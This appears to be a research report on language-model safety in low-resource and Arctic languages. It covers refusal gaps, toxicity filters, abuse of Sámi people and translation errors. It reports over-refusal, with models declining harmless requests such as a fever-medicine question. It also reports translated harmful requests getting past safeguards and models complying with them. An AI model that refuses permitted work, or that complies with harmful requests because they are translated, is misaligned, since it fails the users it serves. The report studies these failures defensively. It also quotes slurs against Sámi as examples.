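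Native speakers rewrote the translated requests to fit local culture, but the models' activations barely distinguished the two versions, so unfamiliar wording does not explain the weaker refusals. Poor comprehension cannot explain every case either. In one example, the Mistral model complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatically correct Swahili, so it had evidently understood the request.

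Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely the models were to begin a response with a standard refusal phrase, either in English or in the language of the request. The probability averaged about 1 percent. It was 3.6 percent in Hausa, which had the weakest refusal signal, and about 0.2 percent in each of the other languages. The strength of the signal therefore doesn't predict which of these languages gets the most refusals. The evidence is also correlational, because Oppong and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, did not change the signal to see whether the answers changed.

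A common refusal direction may exist only among languages that a model already handles fairly well. That would reconcile the low retained shares with the finding that refusal directions run parallel across languages. In Ivanova's results, the directions ran roughly parallel in English and Belarusian, where the model refused most harmful requests, but diverged in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik couldn't reliably control refusals even in those languages.

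Of the four languages, Amharic is the most useful comparison for Inuktitut because its script also consists of characters that mostly stand for syllables, and each takes three bytes. The models often repeated Amharic requests instead of answering them, and Qwen2.5 produced badly corrupted text. Oppong and colleagues suspect that the tokenizers broke Amharic into pieces so small that they distorted the activations before refusal became relevant. The same could happen with Inuktitut syllabics.

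### Counting lost refusals

The refusal gap is the simplest measure of what a model loses between languages. If *R_en* is the share of harmful requests that it refuses in English, and *R_L* the share of the same requests that it refuses in language *L*, then

refusal gap = R_en − R_L

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, proposed a second measure, Refusal Centroid Drift, which gives the loss as a share of the English rate:

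RCD = 1 − R_L / R_en

Suppose one model refuses 90 percent of requests in English and 70 percent in another language, while a weaker one refuses 40 and 20 percent. Both have a refusal gap of 0.20, but the first has lost 22 percent of its English refusals and the second has lost half. RCD captures this difference. Its name refers to the center of a cluster of activations, but it uses only counts of refusals and does not directly measure activations.

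Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages. The published RCD values match the simple refusal gap, not the results of the formula above. The last column of the table shows the values calculated with that formula from the published rates, which are approximate.

| Language | Refusal rate | Refusal gap | RCD by the formula |
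|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Yoruba | 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Igala, which has about two million speakers, had the largest loss. It has very little presence in language technology, which makes it the most similar of the four to an Arctic language. With 14 requests, however, a single answer changes a rate by seven percentage points.

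The gap is also hard to interpret because two design choices could make it look larger than it was. Faruna put the English requests bluntly but gave those in the other languages a culturally familiar framing, so the requests differed in style as well as language. The software that counted refusals looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count Gemini's refusals in Igala as compliance if they didn't include one.

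### When an answer is neither help nor refusal

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) used a better-matched set of 100 harmful requests from two established English collections, each paired with a Somali translation checked by Dahir, a native speaker. The requests cover seven kinds of harm, including hate speech, self-harm and weapons. Four small open-weight models answered each request once in each language, under a standing English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. A judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) sorted the 800 answers into refusals, compliance and unclear output, and Dahir labeled the 34 it declined to grade.

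| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 0.93 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0.40 |

The gaps between English and Somali are too large to be due to chance. Llama refused 93 of the requests only in English and none only in Somali. Earlier figures on Unkad Labs' *SomaliBench* page list Llama's English refusal rate as 0.97 instead of 1.00. The two versions differ by 14 refusals across the four models, the same number Dahir found among the answers the judge had declined to grade.

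Llama complied with 12 percent of the harmful requests in Somali, and most of its other answers were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Aya, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, had a refusal gap of 0.78 but complied with fewer harmful requests in Somali (4) than in English (17).

Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali. Llama and Aya each answered only 2 percent helpfully, Qwen none and Gemma 32 percent, so three of the four models could do almost nothing useful in Somali. Aya refused 34 percent of the harmless requests and only 5 percent of the harmful ones. The comparison is rough because a human graded the responses to the harmless requests, while a judge model did most of the grading for the harmful ones, but Aya's refusals in Somali clearly weren't a reliable response to harm.

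Some of the gap may have causes other than safety training failing to transfer. The English requests come from well-known collections that developers may have used in training, while the Somali translations were new to the models. Three of the models also ran in a compressed form, which could have damaged their Somali more than their English. Rare words and heavy splitting by the tokenizer probably contribute too, but they don't explain how the models ranked by refusal rate. All four tokenizers used 2.2 to 2.5 tokens per Somali word, about as many as Mistral's tokenizer uses for Northern Sámi. Gemma, whose tokenizer used the fewest, refused most often, but Aya refused least often even though its tokenizer used the second fewest.

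The result of a safety test can depend on how it treats unclear answers. *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset in ten African languages, comes with a grader that has only two labels, refusal and non-refusal, so a garbled answer that contains no refusal counts as a safety failure. A test that looks only for harmful content has the opposite problem. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) points out that such a test gives a garbled answer the same label as a genuine refusal. Of 200 harmless answers that four small models gave in Chinese and Hindi, only 40 percent were genuine refusals. In just over half, the model declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. For an Arctic language, where garbled answers are likely, a test would need to report refusals, harmful answers and garbled answers separately.

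Garbled output can be harmful even when it contains no dangerous instructions. Someone who writes to a chatbot in Greenlandic about suicide may need a clear answer that points to help, and a meaningless reply doesn't give them one.

### Larger and newer models

Most of the models with the widest gaps are small or several years old, and larger ones tend to do better. In 2023, harmful requests translated into low-resource languages got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in 79 percent of cases, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. Later results with plain translation are usually less alarming, but few concern small languages.

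The broadest comparison is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), in which national AI safety institutes and other government bodies tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Participants contributed more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human raters judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. This standard is broader than refusal because some prompts were harmless.

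On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Results in all languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. On privacy, results in English were worse than in several other languages. Differences were larger in other tests. When prompts tried to override the models' instructions, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm, so which model is used can matter more than which language.

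These results are much better than those for Somali, but the languages are also much larger. Even Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, which were among the less well-resourced languages in the exercise, each have tens of millions of speakers, and raters found more meaningless or invented answers in these three. Canada's institute took part but worked on Cantonese, and the exercise included no indigenous Arctic language.

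Some evidence on commercial models is consistent with this. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* examined answers without harmful content from models of 27 to 31 billion parameters and from closed-weight models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. In each of its languages, 70 to 91 percent of these answers were genuine refusals, so their safety did not depend mainly on the models' inability to write the language. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when women describe controlling partners, found that two systems "held the line in every language". The languages it discusses include Catalan, Hindi and Chinese, which all have far more text available than Greenlandic.

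Models can also become too cautious. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested twelve South Asian languages in *IndicSafe* and found that safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. Some models showed over-refusal (declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones) in low-resource scripts. A similar failure in Inuktitut would be a chatbot refusing to say how much fever medicine a child may take because it recognizes little in the question besides the word for a drug.

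Current flagship models are considerably stronger than any named in these studies. They may well refuse more reliably in Northern Sámi than Llama 3.1 8B does in Somali, but nobody appears to have published a measurement. Small models will remain relevant because people can run them cheaply and adapt them to a language without asking the developer.

### Whether poor fluency keeps people safe

If a chatbot writes gibberish in Inuktitut, its dangerous instructions will be gibberish too. One could conclude that small languages protect themselves and that developers needn't worry about refusals until their models can write these languages. A simple product shows how far this argument goes. For a harmful request,

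risk = P(model understands) × P(model complies, if it understands) × P(answer is usable, if it complies)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model understands half of the harmful requests in some language, complies with 90 percent of those and writes a usable answer in 30 percent of the cases where it complies. The chance that a harmful request succeeds is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.135, or about one in seven. Poor fluency reduces the danger. If the model complied with every request it understood and always wrote usable answers, half of all harmful requests would succeed.

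If better training raises understanding to 0.95 and usable answers to 0.9, while the refusal rate stays at 10 percent, the risk becomes 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77, almost six times as high. To bring the risk back to 0.135, the model would have to refuse 84 percent of the harmful requests it understands.

Speakers would not choose to keep this protection, because it works only while the chatbot is useless to them. With the original numbers, a parent with a harmless question would get a usable answer only 15 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.3), even if the model never refused. After the improvement, the figure would be about 86 percent.

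Real models show the same pattern. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged a sample of 2,160 answers, rating separately whether the model had understood the request and whether its answer was harmful.

| Model | Understood in Yoruba | Refused in Yoruba | Harmful answers in Yoruba | Harmful answers in English |
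|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 0% | 11% | 34% |
| Aya 101 | 28% | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 0% | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 55% | 6% | 13% |

The first five models almost never refused in Yoruba, and those that understood it better gave more harmful answers. Gemini understood Yoruba best, but it refused more than half of the requests and gave few harmful answers. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to even fewer requests, 1 percent, but only because it understood so little Yoruba. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, Qwen3 understood 87 percent of the requests and gave harmful answers to 28 percent, twice as many as in English.

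The ratings of understanding are imperfect. The raters scored Llama 3.1 8B as giving harmful answers to more requests than it understood, which is possible only because they scored harm and understanding separately. GPT-4o mini's score for understanding was higher in Yoruba than in English, where it was 50 percent. It refused 47 percent of the English requests, so the raters may have marked many short refusals as showing no understanding. The broad differences between the models are too large to be explained by such errors.

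Gemini's result also helps interpret Faruna's test. In both studies, a Gemini Flash model refused about 55 percent of the harmful requests in Yoruba. Faruna counts the remaining 45 percent as compliance, while Anyanwu and colleagues' raters judged only 6 percent of the answers harmful. Although the model versions and requests differed, counting missing refusals is clearly a poor substitute for checking what the answers contain.

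Developers often can't change each probability in the product independently. Understanding a language better may also help a model recognize harm in it. Gemma 2 9B wrote the best Somali of the four models Dahir tested, and it refused most often. However, it also gave the most usable harmful answers. The models complied in 30 Somali answers, but Dahir found only nine of these to be coherent passages in Somali, all from Gemma.

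A model may also read a language better than it writes it, as *Omnilingual MT* reports for many small languages. If it understands a harmful request in Northern Sámi and answers in Norwegian, its poor written Sámi does not limit the harm. If 90 percent of its Norwegian answers are usable and the other numbers stay the same, the risk is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41, three times as high as before.

A model's fluency in an Arctic language can improve quickly. In *How multilingual are multilingual LLMs?*, Sälevä and Lignos found that unmodified mainstream models were unsuitable for translating between Northern Sámi and Finnish, but that even fairly small amounts of translated text helped a lot. NorMistral's developers also greatly improved translation with very little Sámi text. Neither project needed examples of refusals to make these gains.

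Training a model on a new language can make it refuse less often. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments in which models became less safe after training on only harmless text in new languages, including invented ones. A team that adapts a chatbot to Inuktitut with harmless text could therefore improve its understanding and fluency while weakening its refusals. The team would notice only if it tested harmful requests in Inuktitut before and after the training, alongside the translations and exam questions that developers usually check.

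## What toxicity filters miss and what they wrongly block

If a chatbot fails to refuse a harmful request in Northern Sámi or Inuktitut, a toxicity filter may still stop it. Social networks and newspapers use similar filters on what people write to each other. Nobody appears to have measured how often filters miss threats or block harmless messages in a Sámi or Inuit language, so conclusions about those languages must be inferred from how filters work and which languages their makers list. The direct evidence about abuse of Sámi people comes from Norway and Sweden and mostly concerns the majority languages.

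### Three ways to check a message

A service can pass the message straight to a multilingual classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as threats and insults. The classifier turns the message into activations, *h*, and computes a score for each category:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labeled messages. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the threshold for blocking might be 0.7. Most labeled messages are in large languages, so the classifier relies on cross-lingual transfer for the rest. If its training data contained very little Inuktitut, a threat and a greeting may get similar scores. The formula produces a score even for text the classifier can't interpret, and that score can't be distinguished from a reliable one by its value alone.

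Long words also make filtering harder. In Greenlandic, *asavakkit* means "I love you" and *asanngilakkit* means "I don't love you". The negation is inside the word, and the same element can turn a threat into a promise not to hurt someone. A classifier that has seen the start of a word but never this form of it may assign it the opposite meaning. A threshold that works in one language can also fail in another. Perspective, a widely used filter from Google's unit Jigsaw, gave German text considerably higher toxicity scores than other languages, even when the content was the same. A threshold that suits English would therefore block too much German, and nobody knows whether it would block too much or too little Sámi.

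Another design translates the message into English and runs an English filter on the result. Microsoft invites developers to build its Inuktitut and Inuinnaqtun translator into their own apps, so anyone could assemble such a system today. It catches an insult only if two steps succeed:

P(caught) = P(insult survives translation) × P(English filter catches it)

A filter that checks English translations catches an insult only if the translation preserves it and the filter then recognizes it. If, hypothetically, one step worked 60 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, the filter would catch 48 percent of insults. Parliamentary debates contain few insults, so a translator that learned Inuktitut largely from them may replace an insult with something polite. Even a correct translation can lose the insult. *Hate crime against the Sami minority* (Wallin and Huuva, 2024), a study for Sweden's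 crime prevention council, gives *fjälljude*, "mountain Jew", as an example of the abuse Sámi receive. In English, "Mountain Jews" is the ordinary name of a Jewish community from the Caucasus, so an English filter could easily let the translation pass.

Translation can also make a harmless message look harmful. An Inuktitut message about butchering a seal mentions knives, blood and cutting. If the translation leaves out the seal, the rest may read like a description of an assault.

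The oldest method compares each word with a list of offensive ones. Lists need no labeled messages, so they can cover many languages with little work. Meta chose the word-list tool ETOX for the speech translation system described in *Seamless* (2023) because the tool covered 200 languages, more than any other toxicity detector. But in Inuktitut these lists have the same weakness as blocklists for training text, because words have too many forms to list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insulting stem can take one of 20 pieces, or none, in each of two positions, followed by one of 100 endings. It then has 21 × 21 × 100 = 44,100 forms, and the list must include each one in both Latin letters and syllabics.

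Listing only the stem doesn't solve this, because sounds change where parts of a word join and harmless words may begin with the same letters. Linguists in Greenland and Tromsø have written grammar rules that split words into their parts. A list of stems combined with such rules would work much better than a list of whole words. Like any list, it would still miss insults made entirely of ordinary words, and it would flag harmless uses of words with two meanings. In Swedish, for example, *lapp* is an offensive name for a Sámi person but also the everyday word for a slip of paper.

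### Which languages the filters cover

None of the main filters lists a Sámi, Inuit or Yupik language. Microsoft's *Language support* has 107 entries for Azure AI Content Safety, its filter for developers. These include Māori, Hawaiian and Somali. Microsoft has specifically trained and tested the filter in only eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. It warns that quality may vary in the others, which include Norwegian, Swedish, Danish, Finnish and Russian.

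The 107 supported entries include "Unknown language" and Bulgarian in Latin letters. The list is nearly identical to the language list of mC4, a multilingual web corpus that Google released in 2020, which contains the same odd entries. "Supported" therefore probably means that the underlying model has seen some web text in a language, which is weak evidence that the filter works in that language. An Inuktitut message may not trigger an error either, since the service detects the language automatically and may treat the text as unknown or mistake it for another language.

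Other companies give less detail. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that the new filter beat its predecessor in 98 percent of the 40 languages tested. Its examples of low-resource languages are Khmer and Swati, which have millions of speakers, and it names no Arctic language. OpenAI still offered the filter to developers in 2026. The filter checks text and images but not audio, so it can check a voice message only after another program transcribes it.

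Alibaba Cloud claims "consistent, high quality safety performance" in 119 languages and dialects for its open-weight filter Qwen3Guard. These include no Sámi or Inuit language, and the only Uralic languages are Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian. Perspective covers 18 languages. Jigsaw's *How it Works* lists Swedish and Russian among them, but not Norwegian, Danish or Finnish. Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no help moving to another service.

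The datasets researchers use to test for toxic language have the same gap. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers and found safety datasets in 111 languages. Fewer than 11 percent of the datasets included any Uralic language, which could be Finnish or Hungarian rather than Sámi. The review's breakdown by language family doesn't mention the family that includes Inuktitut and Greenlandic. But the review left out papers about a single language, so it could have missed a dataset made only for Sámi.

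RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts, two of the best-known datasets, contain text openings that may lead a model to write something toxic. People translated and labeled the prompts in RTP-LX. PolygloToxicityPrompts is much larger and relies on web text and toxicity scores from Perspective, which limits it to languages that Perspective handles. A dataset built this way can't show how a filter performs in a language that no filter covers yet.

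Comparing two filters with each other is a poor substitute for labels from speakers. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, had three models label requests in 12 European languages. The labels matched in more than 90 percent of cases, yet two of the models, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, still showed "noticeable discrepancies". Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, explains how both can be true:

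κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The requests had been designed to be harmful. If two filters each labeled a random 95 percent of them harmful, they would agree in 90.5 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), and kappa would be zero. Two filters that flagged nearly every Inuktitut message would agree just as often.

### Abuse written in the majority languages

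Even a perfect filter for the Sámi languages would miss much of the abuse that Sámi people face, because that abuse is written in Norwegian, Swedish or Finnish. Filters cover those languages better, but they also have to recognize hostility toward a small indigenous people whom their developers may know little about.

The most detailed study is Amnesty International Norge's *Negative holdninger og stereotypier om samer på Facebook* (2023), on negative attitudes and stereotypes about Sámi. The analysis firm Analyse & Tall collected about 196,000 comments from the Facebook pages of Norwegian media and politicians. Of these, 38,623 mentioned a Sámi topic, and the analysts read 7,598 of them, a random fifth. A quarter of the comments they read expressed a negative attitude or stereotype, most often that Sámi stand in the way of progress or aren't really an indigenous people. About 1 percent were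 hate speech, which the firm defined as verbal attacks or degrading comments based on ethnic origin. Moderators and Facebook's tools had already removed other comments, so people must have written more hate speech than the analysts saw.

A word list would miss much of the hostility. In 2019 a Norwegian court convicted a man of hate speech for several posts. One of them, written in northern dialect, mocked Sámi clothing as a clown costume and claimed that you can tell a Sámi by the smell of lighter fluid. It contains no slur and refers to the people only by the neutral word *same*. Some comments in Amnesty's study that call for removing Sámi from the country or the streets also contain no slurs.

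Wallin and Huuva describe similar abuse in Sweden, based on 67 police reports and interviews with 43 people. *Lappjävel*, "Lapp bastard", was by far the most common phrase. The abuse appeared in community and hunting groups on Facebook, under news articles, and in Snapchat messages to young Sámi. Some people threatened to kill reindeer in order to "exterminate" the Sámi, which a filter could mistake for a remark about animals. The study can't show how common any of this is, and victims seldom reported verbal insults to the police.

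In a survey cited by Amnesty, Norway's national human rights institution, NIM (2022), found that over 15 percent of people in the country, and over 30 percent in the north, had witnessed hate speech or harassment against Sámi. Folkehelseinstituttet's *Hets og diskriminering av samer*, a 2024 review of 32 studies from Norway, Sweden and Finland, calls for more research on nearly every aspect of discrimination on social media.

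These studies concern Sámi, but filters probably have the same trouble with abuse of Inuit. The Danish word *grønlænderstiv*, literally "stiff as a Greenlander", means very drunk, and it uses the ordinary name for Greenlanders. "Eskimo" offends many Inuit in Canada and Greenland, while some people in Alaska use it for themselves, so a filter that treats the word the same way everywhere will either miss some offensive uses or block some acceptable ones.

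Analyse & Tall also tested a detector on abuse of Sámi. The firm gave GPT-4 the analysts' written rules and had it sort the comments they had already read. The published error figures are about 13 percent false positives and 6 percent false negatives. They match the published overall score only if both are shares of all comments, which gives these results per 100 comments:

| | GPT-4 flagged | GPT-4 did not flag |
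|---|---|---|
| Negative, according to analysts | 19 | 6 |
| Not negative, according to analysts | 13 | 62 |

GPT-4 thus caught 19 of 25 negative comments, or 76 percent, and 19 of its 32 flags were right, or 59 percent. The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect detector:

F1 = 2 × 19 / (2 × 19 + 13 + 6) ≈ 0.67

GPT-4 received each comment without the surrounding conversation and had trouble with comments that repeated someone else's prejudice in order to criticize it. A filter meant to protect a Sámi woman could therefore remove her post if she quotes an insult she has received. The firm then used GPT-4 to classify 4,483 comments from public Facebook groups and, after correcting for the model's errors, estimated that 37 percent were negative. Current models would probably do better, but no newer test on abuse of Sámi seems to be available.

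Norwegian also has a more general detector, an open-source program described in Nordic Safe Cities' *Angrep hat i den offentlige debatten på Facebook* (2023) that looks for verbal attacks of all kinds. Its developers ran it on nearly 10.5 million comments. Such a program may easily detect *lappjävel*, but the claim that Sámi aren't indigenous may not count as an attack. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) notes that research on detecting hate speech in Norwegian, Swedish and Danish is still limited compared with English. A search found no detectors for Sámi, Inuktitut or Greenlandic.

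Detectors also go out of date. In Amnesty's study, the share of negative comments rose to nearly a third in early 2023, during protests over wind turbines at Fosen. Norway's supreme court had found that the turbines violated Sámi herders' rights. OsloMet's *How Machine Learning Uncovers Hidden Trends in Online Hate* warns that models trained on text from a short period may miss coded expressions used at other times.

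### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose people write 10,000 messages in Inuktitut, 100 of them toxic, and a filter catches 40 percent of the toxic messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody has published real ones. The filter would catch 40 toxic messages and miss 60. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so only 40 of its 535 flags, about 7 percent, would be right.

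In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are toxic, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

| Change to the example | Toxic messages caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 | 495 | 7% |
| The filter catches all toxic messages | 100 of 100 | 495 | 17% |
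| It flags 0.5% of harmless messages, not 5% | 40 of 100 | about 50 | 45% |
| 4% of messages are toxic, not 1% | 160 of 400 | 480 | 25% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more abuse. The 1 percent figure is a plausible starting point because it matches the share of hate speech left on Norwegian pages in Amnesty's study. OsloMet describes Norwegian research, not about Sámi, in which the share of hateful comments rose from roughly 1 to 4 percent over 12 years. In communities where nearly everyone knows each other, the share could be lower, which would make an even smaller proportion of flags correct.

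GPT-4's error rates in Amnesty's test would give worse results than the invented ones. GPT-4 flagged 13 of every 75 comments that analysts considered harmless, or about 17 percent. If 1 percent of 10,000 messages were toxic, that would mean roughly 1,700 false alarms for 76 correct ones. A detector that looks tolerable on heated debates can therefore be useless on ordinary conversation, though these figures aren't a forecast, because stereotypes are harder to judge than open threats.

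If 200 people wrote the 10,000 messages in a month, each would write about 50 and lose two or three harmless ones. Many services suspend users after repeated violations. If three flags in a month led to a suspension, and each of 50 harmless messages had an independent 5 percent chance of a flag, 46 percent of innocent users would be suspended. At a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, which might be realistic in English, only 0.2 percent would be. In practice, the errors would fall repeatedly on the same people, because a word that triggers the filter once will trigger it again, and some people need that word for their work or family name.

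Users can avoid this by writing in English or Norwegian, but that would leave less Inuktitut or Sámi online for learners and for training the next model. The 60 missed messages also do damage. According to research cited by Amnesty, many young Sámi have stopped taking part in discussions where they might receive or see ugly comments. A bad filter could therefore drive people away both by blocking harmless messages and by missing toxic ones.

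### What to do when no filter works

A service could block every message in a language that its filter doesn't support. In the example, this stops all 100 toxic messages along with 9,900 harmless ones, so 1 percent of the blocked messages are toxic. It also shuts out the parent who speaks only Inuktitut and asks about fever medicine. Blocking might make sense for a short time during a coordinated attack, but a permanent block means nobody can use the service in that language.

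Letting everything through avoids false alarms but leaves all 100 toxic messages in place. In a chatbot, it also lets through harmful requests that outsiders have run through a translator. A company can limit that risk by also checking the chatbot's answers, which helps most when they are in Norwegian or English. It can also translate messages and block only those that score very high for the most serious harms, such as help with weapons. It would have to set that threshold using messages that speakers have labeled.

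Speakers can judge sarcasm, dialect and old family quarrels, which no current filter can do, and small communities produce little enough text for human review to be practical. At ten seconds each, one person could read all 10,000 messages in about 28 hours. Reading only the 535 flagged messages would take an hour and a half, but the reader would miss 60 toxic ones.

That person is hard to find. Moderators may know both the writer and the target. Wallin and Huuva found that hate crimes against Sámi often occur in small communities where the victim knows the perpetrator, so a moderator who removes a neighbor's comment may face consequences offline. A moderator from another town or country could face less pressure but might miss local references. The work is also unpleasant, and the few people who could do it are also needed to teach, translate and interpret. Moderating private chatbot conversations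 is also difficult because users expect an answer within seconds and may not want anyone from their community to read the question.

For a public forum, the best of these choices is probably to publish messages by default and pay several speakers to handle complaints and read a random sample. A filter could suggest which messages they should read first, but it should not be able to delete any. The random sample would also show how much abuse the filter misses and provide the first real error rates for an Arctic language.

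## How reliable the answers are

A harmless question, such as the parent's about fever medicine, may pass the filter and get an answer in Inuktitut, but that answer can still contain words that don't exist or give the wrong dose. Researchers have studied such errors mainly in translation, where they can compare the output with a sentence whose meaning they know. It is harder to test whether a chatbot's own answers are true, and for Sámi most of the necessary tests don't exist. The translation studies and the Greenlandic Wikipedia case concern Arctic languages directly. Some of the evidence on remedies comes from India, and applying it to Inuktitut or Sámi is inference.

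### Errors that a learner cannot see

A chatbot builds words from tokens, and it can combine them into words that don't exist. In Greenlandic, it can join a real stem to real endings in an order that the grammar forbids. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, an article on the position of the language, mentions meaningless words that translation programs left on Wikipedia pages. A word that is missing from the dictionary may still be correct, because Inuit languages form countless words that no dictionary lists. A new word may also be deliberate. According to Up Here, the First Nation of Na-Cho Nyäk Dun in the Yukon plans to use AI to propose words for things that have no name in Northern Tutchone, a Dene language. Elders will check the proposals, but the First Nation's dialect has six fluent speakers left, so few people could catch a bad one.

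A fluent sentence can also have the wrong meaning. Elsner and Needle (2023), in *Translating a low-resource language using GPT-3 and a human-readable dictionary*, asked GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to translate an Inuktitut word meaning "I don't feel like watching it". It answered "I love him/her/it". GPT-3 had translated the part of the word that means "feel an emotion" as "love" and left out the part that means "watch". Nothing in the English would alert a reader to the error. A model can make the same kind of mistake when it writes Inuktitut. In a warning not to exceed a dose, the "not" may be a few letters inside a long word, and a learner who doesn't know that part won't notice that it is missing.

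Other answers are well written but false, so checking the grammar would not reveal the error. Elsner and Needle told GPT-3 that *kisarvik* means "a place to anchor a boat", defined the first part of the word, and asked what *vik* means. *Vik* marks the place where something happens, but GPT-3 answered "bay, inlet, or cove", probably because *vik* means "bay" in Norwegian and Swedish. The wrong answer is plausible because boats do anchor in bays. Hypothetically, a chatbot could confuse facts about countries in a similar way and answer a Greenlandic question about school rules with the Danish rules.

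The hardest error for an outsider to notice is an authentic story credited to the wrong people. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher at Queen's University in Canada, told Up Here that ChatGPT might answer a request for an Algonquin story with a similar Cree one and not tell the user. Sherbert was describing a risk, not an observed case. Many indigenous peoples pass on stories orally and few of these are online, so a model uses whatever related text it has. When asked about the Sámi, a model would usually favor Northern Sámi customs, because the other Sámi languages have much less text. Image tools can make the same kind of error. The Sámi AI Lab finds that standard ones often lack the nuance to represent Sámi handicraft, and it has trained one to depict the *gákti*, the traditional Sámi dress, of Ullsfjord. Someone from elsewhere might not notice if an image showed a *gákti* from the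 wrong region.

### GPT-3 and the parts of Inuktitut words

Elsner and Needle tested whether GPT-3 could translate Inuktitut words into English if it received the meaning of each part. They took words and translations from Uqausiit, a dictionary by Nunavut's Inuit language authority, and split the words with Uqailaut, a program that applies hand-written grammar rules. In one version of the test, the only help GPT-3 got from the dictionary was five sample translations. In others, it also received definitions of the parts, with or without an example of each part in use.

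| Inuktitut word | Meaning | GPT-3 without definitions | GPT-3 with definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *saviggirunnaqtutit* | You can bring your knife | We are thankful | you are able to bring a snow-knife |
| *tuktuliaqsimajut* | They are out caribou hunting | We are learning | they have gone caribou hunting |
| *sanaji* | a worker | I understand | a worker; a maker |
| *uvunga* | to this spot here | Peace | longing for |

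Without the definitions, GPT-3 scored 0.44 BLEU. Pasting the definitions together without using a model scored 6.19. GPT-3 reached 13.29 with definitions and examples, and 16.65 when it was also given the five sample translations. The best setup, in which it could produce several answers, averaged 18.47. An ordinary translation program trained on the Nunavut debates had scored 35.0, but on a different test.

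The dictionary largely stopped GPT-3 from making up whole meanings, but some grammatical errors remained, such as one version that turned the knife sentence into a question. GPT-3 mistranslated *uvunga* because it used the wrong dictionary entry for *unga*, which can mean "to long for" at the start of a word and "to" a place at the end. Adding a short grammar lesson to the instructions didn't help, and asking the model to reason through the grammar step by step made the results worse, partly because it lost pieces along the way.

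GPT-3 did much worse at the reverse task, which produced the "bay" error. It had to define the missing part of a word, given the word's translation and its other parts, and scored below 3 BLEU. Elsner and Needle warn against showing such definitions to learners, because the definitions sound plausible. They would let only native speakers use them as dictionary drafts.

The study established that GPT-3 had almost no command of Inuktitut and that its answers gave no sign of this. It can't show how a chatbot performs today, because the model is several generations old and the version tested had no chat training. The test covered 219 words, all of which the splitting program could handle, and software scored the answers because the researchers had no access to native speakers.

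### Between Finnish and Northern Sámi

Sälevä and Lignos (2026) tested newer models, all open-weight and with at most 32 billion parameters. The models translated 2,000 general sentences from a collection made at UiT The Arctic University of Norway and 151 sentences from the Finnish broadcaster YLE. The researchers then trained some models further on 25,106 sentence pairs, also from UiT. The table gives BLEU scores.

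| Model | Into Sámi, general | Into Sámi, news | Into Finnish, general | Into Finnish, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Aya 101 13B | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| TranslateGemma 27B | 4.5 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.5 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| MADLAD-400 10B | 10.8 | 9.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 |
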